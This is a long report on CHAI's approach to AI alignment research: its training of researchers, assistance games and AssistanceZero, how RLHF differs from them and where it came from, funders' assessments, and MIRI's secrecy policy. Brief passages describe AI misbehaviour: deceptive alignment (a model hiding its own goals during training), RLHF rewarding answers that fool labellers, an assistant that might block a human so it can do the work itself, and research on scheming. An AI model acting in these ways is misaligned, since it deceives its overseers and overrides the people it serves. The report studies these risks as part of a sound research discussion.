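The cost per researcher is harder to compare. Dividing CHAI's grants by its number of graduates would exaggerate its spending on each student's training, because the grants also paid for staff, workshops and the research itself. Doctoral students also produce papers for most of their five or six years, while someone on a three-month placement may spend much of it learning what the open problems are.

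Later careers are also hard to compare, because both institutions could claim someone who finishes a doctorate and then joins MATS, or who does a placement first and uses the result to apply for a doctorate. A fair test would follow people who started with similar records and took different routes. It would also have to allow for selection, since both Berkeley and the competitive short programmes choose people who were likely to do well anyway.

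The two routes depend on each other. Filan, who learned to do research in Russell's group, now helps to run MATS. Owain Evans, a CHAI affiliate who leads a research group in Berkeley, mentors people through it. MATS relies on experienced mentors, and CHAI has trained some of them.

### Professors who can train others

Only a university can award doctorates, and professors decide which doctoral students to admit and which colleagues to hire. A professor with tenure can bring new students into alignment research for decades, even if donors lose interest in it, though a researcher at a non-profit may have more influence on the field in a given year.

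Hadfield-Menell's appointment at MIT is CHAI's best evidence that its approach could lead to a professorship at a major university. Russell believed that Hadfield-Menell was the first person hired by such a university whose job talk (the research presentation candidates give to the department) focused on the risks of misalignment and on CHAI's new model. Russell put the claim cautiously, and CHAI can't have known the content of every other candidate's talk. Still, the appointment is stronger evidence of legitimacy than the acceptance of the CIRL paper, because the MIT department heard the argument about AI risk before hiring him, while NIPS's referees could approve the paper without considering that argument.

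It is hard to imagine MIT hiring Hadfield-Menell on the strength of forum posts. In September 2020, when he and Shah were both about to finish, he had 33 publications and 519 citations. Shah had far fewer of both, partly because he had changed subject in his fourth year and partly because he put so much work into his newsletter. Shah went to DeepMind and may never have wanted to be a professor, but his publication record would have made an academic post much harder to get. Academic hiring is where CHAI's preference for selective conferences seems most likely to have made a difference in itself. Publishing in them wasn't sufficient, and Hadfield-Menell also had three well-known supervisors to recommend him.

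The other professors are less clear examples. Fisac, Sadigh and Bajcsy all work on robots that interact with people, and departments were hiring in that area without CHAI's help. Russell counted 33 of the 44 papers Sadigh had published since July 2016, and 12 of Fisac's 21, as directly related to CHAI's goals. Both counts depend on his own judgment, and referees would have seen many of the papers as ordinary robotics. Professors can also change direction, so CHAI can't rely on its graduates to keep promoting assistance games.

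Hadfield-Menell runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT, and he receives so many enquiries from prospective students that he asks them to fill in a form instead of emailing him. The group lists a 2025 paper on assistance games, but its members have also gone well beyond the problems he became known for, with papers on faked videos and the risks of AI models that anyone can download.

One of Hadfield-Menell's students, Stephen Casper, is already a professor. Casper worked with CHAI before his doctorate and co-wrote a 2021 paper with Filan and Russell on the internal structure of neural networks. The Future of Life Institute's *Stephen Casper*, a profile from his time at MIT, names Hadfield-Menell as his adviser and describes Casper as an effective altruist. He is now an assistant professor of public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School, according to MATS's *Stephen Casper (Cas)*. The Berkman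 Klein Center's *Stephen Casper* adds that he leads a research stream at MATS, so he also trains people by a shorter route than a doctorate.

Students have also moved in the other direction. Julian Yocum helped organise a student alignment group at MIT, where Hadfield-Menell advised him, then interned at CHAI and began a doctorate there in 2024. Erdem Biyik earned his doctorate under Sadigh at Stanford, spent a year at CHAI with Russell and Dragan, and became an assistant professor at the University of Southern California.

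## Whether later research and AI developers used the ideas

Former CHAI students work at several AI companies, but that doesn't show that the companies have adopted CHAI's ideas. In the 2020 report, Russell and his staff wrote that the wider field was unlikely to abandon fixed objectives "unless and until there is convincing evidence" that CHAI's new model could replace them in practice. They thought better systems would persuade the AI industry in particular, and suggested starting with recommender systems, digital assistants, personal robots, financial advisers and design software.

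Use of the ideas is a harder test than citations, since a researcher can cite a model without building anything with it. A developer would be using CHAI's model if it built a system that is unsure what its user wants, learns from what the user does, and accounts for that uncertainty when it acts.

### Making the game cheaper to solve

To be practical, CIRL needed a way to solve games much larger than the paperclip example. Malik and colleagues removed the exponential search by using the fact that the human already knows θ. Once a planner has set the robot's response to each of her actions, it can calculate her best action for each value of θ directly, without considering every rule she might follow.

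The researchers tested the method on a cooking game. A person wants one of several meals, such as a sandwich or tomato soup, and the robot doesn't know which. On each turn, each either prepares an ingredient or waits. With two ingredients and three possible recipes, the old method took 395 seconds to find the best plan and the new one took 0.11. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one took 0.16 seconds.

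In the best plans, the person taught the robot what she wanted, as in the paperclip game. In one version, a person who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and a person who wants a sandwich waits for a turn. This would waste time if she were cooking alone, but it lets the robot infer that she doesn't want soup. When she instead acted as though she were alone and the robot interpreted her actions that way, as in standard IRL, the pair failed to make the right meal up to half the time.

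Real people might not think of waiting. Malik and colleagues ran only a small pilot study with people, which they considered encouraging but very preliminary. They also wrote that they were "still far from addressing value alignment" in the real world.

### A helper that builds houses

The next big increase in the scale of assistance games came seven years later, at ICML 2025. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) described them as still "a poorly studied method for training AI assistants". Researchers had largely dismissed them for complex tasks, and earlier examples had fewer than 20 possible goals.

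Their own task takes place in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. The human can see the plan of a house, but the assistant can't. Both can place and break blocks in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and they share a reward for each change that brings the grid closer to the plan. The researchers estimate that there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many for the assistant to store a probability for each.

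The researchers first trained an assistant with PPO, but it did almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lost it points, so it learned not to build. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but they warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the human from building so that it could do the work itself.

Laidlaw and colleagues based their solution, AssistanceZero, on AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by simulating what might happen after each move. Those simulations require the rules and the score, but the assistant isn't told which house the human wants or what she will do next. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to predict both from her actions so far, and used its predictions in the simulations. This separation of prediction from action seems to be what PPO lacked.

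Training the assistant also required a simulated human. The researchers recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and compared several ways of imitating them. After ten minutes, real people had completed 80 per cent of the house on average. Programs that only maximised the reward had finished or nearly finished, while one that copied the recordings had completed about 41 per cent. A program that combined copying with planning reached 75 per cent, so the researchers used it to train the final assistant.

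They compared this assistant with two others, which they built to resemble existing AI products. One had learned to predict human builders, much as a code-completion tool predicts programmers. The other had further training on recordings of an expert helping. All three worked with the same simulated human:

| Assistant | Building actions the human needed | Share of the house the assistant built |
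|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained on an expert's help | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

The researchers then tested the assistants with people. Each participant built the same house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with the expert-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. Participants rated the helpfulness of the expert-trained assistant at 1.7 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the human broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others.

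This is probably the best evidence so far that the new model can work in practice, but the comparison was not demanding. The recordings of expert help came from only nine sessions, whereas companies train their assistants on thousands of examples. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, because a labeller would struggle to judge a single move such as a step to the left. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as its practice houses, so the experiment didn't test Carey's objection, which concerns a machine with a wrong model of what people want.

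The paper left language models to future work but outlined a possible approach. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask clarifying questions. It would also learn the judge's mistakes, so developers would still have to specify success correctly.

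### Two papers from July 2026

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues asked what a learning algorithm can guarantee. In their version of the game, the human and the assistant play many short rounds. In each round, the human has a private preference and takes an action, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. They compared the two players' total reward with what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned.

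Their algorithms run in a reasonable time and eventually earn, on average, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the best possible reward. The researchers also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Progress towards 63 per cent can be slow. The total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round falls as T^(−1/4), and reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds. If she and the assistant agree beforehand on a code that links her actions to the assistant's policies, the same reduction takes only 100 times as many.

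The guarantee applies only if the human also follows an algorithm, which real users won't do. The assistant sees the reward after every round, which makes its task easier than CHAI's original problem, where the machine has to infer from people's behaviour whether it is doing well.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fisac looked for games that are easy to solve exactly. In their example, a human and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks. The human's next block has to go at the side if she wants the first shape, but it can go at the side or on top if she wants the second.

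Suppose the robot thinks there is only a 25 per cent chance that she wants the first shape. If it interprets her actions as though she were working alone, a block at the side can raise that chance to at most 40 per cent, so the robot still builds the second shape. It also builds the second shape if she puts the block on top, so nothing she does on that turn will get her the first. A robot that expects her to communicate through her actions would conclude that a block at the side must mean she wants the first shape, because she would have put the block on top if she wanted the second.

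Lazarski and Fisac proved that in one class of games, this reasoning reveals the human's goal after one move and leads to the best possible play. The class is narrow because each goal must have an action that distinguishes it from the others. They tested the method on the block-building task, which is much smaller than the Minecraft task.

Nearly ten years after the CIRL paper, the main technical advances were still coming from CHAI's own university and its former students. Seventeen people wrote the four papers by Malik, Laidlaw, Ananthakrishnan, Lazarski and their co-authors, and all but Lazarski list Berkeley as an affiliation on at least one of them. Lazarski is at Princeton, but her co-author Fisac trained at CHAI. However, not everyone at Berkeley belongs to CHAI, and Laidlaw and colleagues cite a few small assistance games by other researchers, such as Woodward and colleagues in 2020.

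### How RLHF differs from an assistance game

AI companies used RLHF instead. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The process had three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
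2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict which answers they would prefer.
3. OpenAI used PPO to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model would score highly.

The second step relies on a formula that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had applied to short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. If the model predicts a total reward of R₁ for one clip and R₂ for the other, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

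exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With R₁ = 3 and R₂ = 1, the probability is about 0.88. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until the probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues used about an hour of human feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would be very hard to specify in a hand-written reward function.

The clips in the 2017 experiments lasted one or two seconds. If the table-clearing robot carries a plate out of the picture in clips like these, a labeller can't see whether the plate is going to the sink or the bin, so she may rate the two equally. The reward model then learns that both destinations are fine, and the robot maximises the learned reward as though it were the true one. In an assistance game, the robot would treat her rating as evidence from someone who couldn't see everything, and would still have a reason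 to ask about the bin.

RLHF takes some account of uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people about the clips where the models' predictions varied most. But they trained the robot on the average prediction, so it had no incentive to be careful where the predictions varied. This resembles the second theorem in the CIRL paper, which shows that a robot should act on its average belief about θ once it can learn nothing more. That condition doesn't hold in a conversation with a chatbot, because users reveal more about what they want with every message.

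The labellers also differ from the human in an assistance game, who is the person the machine is helping. OpenAI's contractors judged answers for customers they had never met, without knowing how the customers would use the answers. They agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model with the preferences of a particular group rather than with human values in general.

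Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF also rewards deception, since an answer that fools the labeller scores as well as one that helps. An assistant in an assistance game gains nothing by fooling people, because its reward depends on what they really want. But this advantage comes from assuming such a reward, and companies use labellers because nobody can measure what users really want.

### Whether RLHF came from CHAI

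RLHF has links to CHAI's work on CIRL, but they do not establish that it originated there. Both approaches learn a hidden reward from people. CIRL appeared a year earlier, and Christiano and colleagues cite it, noting that their method could be seen as a specific instance of CIRL in which the human can act only by stating preferences.

But Christiano and colleagues credit the method itself to other researchers. Their algorithm takes the same basic approach as two papers by Akrour and colleagues, from 2012 and 2014, and they ask for feedback in much the same way as a 2012 paper by Wilson and colleagues. All three papers predate CIRL. Christiano and colleagues saw their contribution as making the approach work with deep learning on much harder tasks, and CIRL provided no algorithm for that.

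Being an instance of CIRL is also weak evidence that a method derives from it, because a framework this general will include methods whose inventors had never heard of it. In the 2020 report, Russell described CHAI's new model as strictly more general than the standard one and reported that many problems other safety groups were studying fit within it.

Russell has a better claim to have influenced the motivation for RLHF. Christiano and colleagues open with the difficulty of writing a reward function for a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. They connect this difficulty with concerns about misaligned AI, citing Russell, Bostrom and "Concrete Problems". They also cite Ng and Russell's work on IRL as a possible approach for tasks that people can demonstrate. So Russell helped define the problem, but RLHF would probably have existed without CHAI.

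### What OpenAI cited and what it used

Ouyang and colleagues' paper on one of the first widely used products of alignment research doesn't cite the papers on CIRL, inverse reward design or the off-switch game. It does cite two papers co-written by Abbeel, one of CHAI's founders, but both are about general reinforcement learning methods.

The InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues cites MIRI's "Corrigibility", but only to contrast its own work with alignment research that had often been abstract. InstructGPT contains nothing from "Corrigibility". Christiano and colleagues likewise cited CIRL but took their algorithm from elsewhere, so a citation alone doesn't show that later work used an idea.

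The work that OpenAI did build on came from several kinds of venue. Christiano and colleagues had presented their method at NIPS in 2017. Ouyang and colleagues followed the procedure of a 2019 study of fine-tuning language models, and they cite both that study and PPO as arXiv preprints. The conference can't have been how OpenAI learned about RLHF, because Christiano worked there in 2017, and he and Jan Leike co-wrote both the 2017 and the 2022 papers.

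OpenAI also had practical reasons to keep using it. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The final reinforcement learning run for the largest InstructGPT model took about 1.6 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues called any loss of performance caused by alignment an "alignment tax", and warned that developers might not adopt a technique if the tax was high.

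Assistance games offered nothing comparable in 2022. They didn't yet work on complex tasks, let alone on language, and a developer would have needed a realistic simulation of its users. Even a company that admired the CIRL paper had no way to use it. This supports Russell's 2020 prediction that the field would wait for practical results, and suggests that more papers at NeurIPS would not have been enough to get developers to adopt the idea.

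### How forum ideas reached developers

Ouyang and colleagues also cite an Alignment Forum report on "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a model to reveal what it knows when people can't check its answer. They mention it when discussing whether a model will keep following instructions in situations where nobody has supervised it. OpenAI's researchers were evidently willing to cite work that had not been peer reviewed. But Christiano co-wrote both the report and the InstructGPT paper, so the citation doesn't show that forum posts were reaching developers who had no connection with their authors.

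Deceptive alignment would be a better test. "Risks from Learned Optimization" uses the term for a model that has a goal of its own and behaves well in training so that nobody will change that goal. Laidlaw and colleagues worry about a different kind of deception, in which a model misleads labellers because they reward it for doing so. An assistance game can't represent deceptive alignment, because the machine in it has no aims of its own to hide. Developers worried about hidden goals would find more to use in the forum literature than in CIRL.

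A reference list from 2022 can't show whether developers have used the research since. Evidence of later use might appear in their research agendas and system cards, the reports on a model's abilities and risks that companies publish when they release it. If a system card described a test for hidden goals, the developer evidently took the problem seriously. That wouldn't show that the idea came from the forums, since the developer's staff might have noticed deceptive behaviour in their own models. CHAI's influence is hard to establish for the same reason. An assistant may ask clarifying questions because labellers liked them, not because its developers had read about assistance games.

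The evidence is clearer for RLHF, which reached OpenAI's products through people who worked there and stayed because it was cheap and gave customers better answers. Conference publication may have helped those people build their careers, but nothing in the InstructGPT paper suggests that OpenAI required an idea to have been published at a conference. Before developers replace RLHF with assistance games, someone will probably have to show that assistance games produce a better chatbot at a similar cost. Laidlaw and colleagues have so far tested their version only on building houses in Minecraft.

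## What funders, evaluators and critics concluded

Donors had to decide whether to support CHAI long before anyone could test an assistance game on a complex task. Some explained their reasons, and so did researchers who thought writing for conferences was a poor use of time. These people knew the field well, but most had ties to CHAI, MIRI or a funder that supported both.

### The grant that started CHAI

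In 2016, Open Philanthropy committed $5,555,550 to CHAI over five years. It hoped the centre would make it much easier for researchers curious about AI safety to learn about it, and perhaps to make a career of it. It also thought the centre might give people already in the field more time for their research, and hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would secure a place for safety research within machine learning. Open Philanthropy's staff were studying how philanthropists had built academic fields, and had the impression that successful efforts very often included new research centres. These reasons for funding a university centre don't depend on where it publishes.

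Open Philanthropy's grant probably determined whether CHAI would exist. Russell already had about $2.1 million from three other sources, but most of it had to last ten years, and he didn't plan to announce a centre without substantial extra money. Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else likely to provide it soon.

Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50 per cent chance that, two years later, CHAI would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Its page on the grant doesn't give the outcome, but the spending condition probably failed. CHAI spent $1.65 million in 2020 and $1.25 million in 2021, according to Larks, an Effective Altruism Forum author who reviewed alignment organisations every year. The pandemic held spending down in 2021, and CHAI could have spent more in 2018, but it was probably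 smaller then.

Even if CHAI did fall short, Open Philanthropy kept funding it. In November 2019 it recommended another $200,000 for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019). In 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its main grant with $11,955,246 over five years, a figure that includes a change it made in 2024. That is about $2.4 million a year, compared with $1.1 million under the first grant.

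Open Philanthropy doubled its support, so it was presumably satisfied. It explained what the new money was for (more research and student training) but not what the first five years had achieved. Berkeley staff also reviewed the funder's descriptions of both grants before publication, which is unlikely to have encouraged frank criticism.

Open Philanthropy also funded MIRI, the alternative to CHAI. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, slightly more per year than CHAI's first grant. According to Larks, it did so largely because one reviewer was impressed by MIRI's paper on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. A funder that can ask its own experts to read a paper relies less on a conference's approval than a hiring committee does.

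### A second opinion based on the first

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their charitable giving, attached more importance to publication. Its *Center for Human-Compatible AI* argues that CHAI's ability to give AI safety academic legitimacy is likely to be especially valuable because the field is controversial. It cites three CHAI papers that NeurIPS had accepted, and describes them as some of the safety papers best received by machine learning researchers.

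A paper's acceptance is weak evidence of what researchers thought of it. The referees for two of the three papers, those on CIRL and inverse reward design, barely discussed AI risk. Founders Pledge also credits CHAI with a proof that CIRL leads to AI systems that are "necessarily deferential to humans". The CIRL paper contains no such proof, and the off-switch theorem holds only under conditions that CHAI's own researchers have shown can fail. Donors who relied on this summary would have thought the technical problem was much closer to being solved than it was.

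Founders Pledge's recommendation was also not independent of Open Philanthropy. It drew on the work of current and former Open Philanthropy staff, and deferred to one of them, Daniel Dewey, who saw some evidence that CHAI was helping technical safety research to grow. It also repeated Open Philanthropy's opinion that no comparably senior mainstream researcher was as focused on the worst risks as Russell. Founders Pledge disclosed that it had received several unrelated grants from Open Philanthropy. Its recommendation therefore adds little to Open Philanthropy's earlier decision to fund CHAI.

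### What Larks praised and doubted

Larks was more independent of the funders but had close ties to the researchers, including a past fellowship at MIRI and personal friends at both MIRI and CHAI. By 2021 these conflicts of interest had multiplied and Larks couldn't disclose them all, so Larks told readers of that year's review to assume a possible conflict with every organisation in it.

*2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, which Larks published in December 2017, covers research from 2017 despite its title. Larks shared CHAI's premise that progress depends on persuading AI researchers through good technical work, and was sceptical of popular and political campaigns. Larks thought that CHAI's research was good and its team promising, and praised the analysis in "The Off-Switch Game" and "Should Robots be Obedient?". But neither paper convinced Larks that a machine that learns people's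 values would naturally be corrigible, at least not as strongly as safety would require.

Larks gave CHAI no money that year because CHAI wasn't looking for any. One of Larks's two largest donations went to MIRI, even though Larks found its recent work hard to assess. MIRI had named several posts on its own research forum among its main achievements, but Larks declined to review them until MIRI wrote them up as papers. Larks argued that outsiders, including donors and people who wanted to enter the field, would otherwise find the posts extremely hard to evaluate.

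MIRI's appeal was that hardly anyone else would have done its research. CHAI's strategy looks weaker by that standard, because the better a problem suits NeurIPS, the more likely someone with no interest in safety would have worked on it anyway. The worry is reasonable for research on robots that learn from people, which roboticists were already doing. It is less convincing for assistance games, because Berkeley researchers and their former students were still making most of the progress on them ten years later.

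In 2021 Larks thought that CHAI engaged with academia better than many other safety organisations, especially with the latest research outside safety, but saw a drawback in that not all of its work concerned existential risk. Larks also continued to find gaps in the technical results. One was in a paper by Simon Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which models a machine whose objective covers only some of the things people value. When resources are limited, the machine sacrifices the rest, much as Russell warned in the passage AI Impacts used in its surveys. Larks pointed out that two of the remedies the paper discusses work only if somebody already knows what the objective left out.

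### Polish and the "academia game"

The simplest criticism of conferences is that writing for them takes time away from research. For example, Manheim, Garrabrant and their helpers spent about a hundred hours turning a forum post into a paper, and Chan admits to including theorems partly as "proof of work". One LessWrong commenter recalled that MIRI had written a lot of formal-looking papers for a conference in Puerto Rico, in case a field suddenly formed around them, and that nobody really read them or built on them.

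In a 2026 LessWrong post, a former quantitative trader who had spent about a month learning the field made a much broader criticism. After using the AI model Claude to find and summarise nearly 4,000 safety papers, the author concluded that the vast majority came from people playing the "academia game", in which the aim is to win citations and good jobs rather than to make a catastrophe less likely. The author also complained that academics often test models more than a year old and treat the results as current.

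The post doesn't demonstrate this claim. It doesn't identify the pointless papers or explain how to recognise one. Claude scored each paper for novelty, but the author advised against putting much weight on the scores. The collection also contains too few forum posts to judge whether they are any more useful. And a paper written to get a job may still help others. The author found the collection valuable for locating datasets, including some in little-known papers.

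Critics also blame conferences for toy experiments. CHAI's early papers had them, but referees often asked for something more realistic. A fairer criticism is that referees favour problems researchers can already test with experiments, while much of what worried MIRI concerned machines that nobody had yet built.

### Ideas that disappear from papers

The charge that authors change their work to suit referees is better supported. Hadfield-Menell left an idea out of the CIRL paper because he thought it wouldn't pass review, and Chan's bandit paper no longer mentioned CIRL after a rejection.

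Larks noticed a similar case outside CHAI, in a 2021 paper on imitation learning from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and DeepMind. According to a post on the Alignment Forum, the paper is about "mesa-optimisers", the term used in "Risks from Learned Optimization" for trained models that pursue goals of their own. The paper never uses the word, which made the paper's significance much harder for Larks to understand. Larks suspected that referees were responsible for the omission but had no direct evidence.

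In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares, the first author of "Corrigibility", complained that AI had no venue for results of the form "we used to be confused about X, and now we can say Y", which tend to sound obvious once stated. He apologised that every paper he had written for academic publication did a poor job of explaining what had confused him.

Authors can get round this by publishing a paper for referees and a post for everyone else, as the imitation learning researchers did. But people who read only the conference paper, the readers CHAI most wanted to reach, miss the point about safety. The pressure to leave safety out has probably eased now that 8 per cent of papers at the main machine learning conferences are about it.

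### Slow conferences and fast preprints

Transformer, a news site funded mainly by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gives both sides of the argument about speed in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they don't have time to write.

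Preprints, such as the public copy of the CIRL paper, remove most of the delay for readers. But the authors still have to write the paper and answer the referees, and a rejection can add months of revision.

Preprints also weaken the case for submitting to a conference. Adam Gleave, the CHAI graduate who founded FAR AI, told Transformer that researchers have less incentive to publish at conferences because people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference opens. If he is right, CHAI's strategy brings a paper less attention today than in 2016, although a hiring committee may value the acceptance as much as ever.

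### MIRI's case for secrecy

MIRI's objections went beyond conferences. In 2018 it decided to keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares defended his organisation's decision in a post that also advertised jobs there. His reasons included that MIRI was in a hurry and that explaining half-finished ideas to a wide audience took time. He also said its researchers reported thinking more freely in closed sessions, when they didn't have to worry about where an idea might lead.

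They worried that alignment research might help others build dangerous AI sooner. Soares used two examples from mathematics to explain why this is hard to predict. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. It limits errors but doesn't make computers faster, so publishing a discovery of that kind would be safe. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to developing the machine learning systems that can. If a theory of alignment were more like probability theory, publishing it might speed up AI in general.

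Soares gave no example of alignment research that had done this. In 2017, Larks made the related claim that many papers on narrow safety problems probably bring unsafe human-level AI closer, but deliberately didn't name any of them. Withholding examples makes sense if the danger is real, but it means readers can't check the claim.

RLHF is the most obvious example of alignment research with practical value, because it made language models much more useful. Larks called the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences possibly the best of the year. But the paper was partly OpenAI's own work, so the company would have had the method even if NIPS had never published it. CHAI's assistance games are a much weaker example, since no developer appears to have built a major product with them.

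The argument for secrecy also applies to the Alignment Forum, since a result too dangerous to publish at NeurIPS is also too dangerous to post on a website anyone can read. MIRI's secrecy policy was therefore an alternative to both conferences and public forums.

Soares expected the policy to make it substantially harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, attract donors and get useful criticism. He compared MIRI's unfinished ideas to the physicist Michael Faraday's long notes on electricity and magnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later reduced to a few equations. He argued that most scientists could safely ignore the notes and wait for the equations. But Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday, and under MIRI's policy an outside researcher who could have done the same with its ideas would not have been able to read them.

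In December 2020 MIRI announced that it was winding down the research programme it had begun in 2017, which it called a disappointment. Most of its engineers left. MIRI spent $7.5 million that year, more than four times what CHAI spent. Speculative research often fails, so secrecy may not have caused the failure, but it kept outsiders from spotting problems early and from learning much afterwards.

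### Errors and outsiders

The main charge against forums is that a small group of like-minded people will miss one another's mistakes. In support, Transformer cites complaints from language-processing researchers that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the detailed study of a model's inner workings, often ignored mainstream venues and reinvented existing methods. Transformer also cites a paper that compares research on scheming (AI systems secretly pursuing their own aims) to attempts 50 years ago to teach language to apes. In both cases, its authors argue, researchers who expected a dramatic result were too ready to see one.

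Both criticisms are informed, but neither identifies a specific error that forum readers missed and referees would have caught. Referees also make mistakes, as some did with CIRL and Chan's paper. They are unpaid and overworked, and enough of them now have ChatGPT do their reviews that ICML has issued a statement condemning the practice.

Forums can put outsiders off. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher has to win the trust of existing members, usually by posting good work on LessWrong, and a job in alignment isn't enough. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has warned that claims made on LessWrong lead some established academics to think its users are confident but ignorant. When he asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual venues, they tended to reply that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't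 know how to write machine learning papers, or that they were too busy.

Some readers who replied to Transformer thought its criticism was several years out of date. One said organisations training new safety researchers now recruit well beyond the old online communities, and doubted that academia would look any less insular in a fair comparison. Another said most MATS scholars publish at a main conference, and those who don't work on things academics find uninteresting. Neither gave figures, but MATS led more safety papers than Google DeepMind in the count of conference papers, which supports the claim that its scholars publish there.
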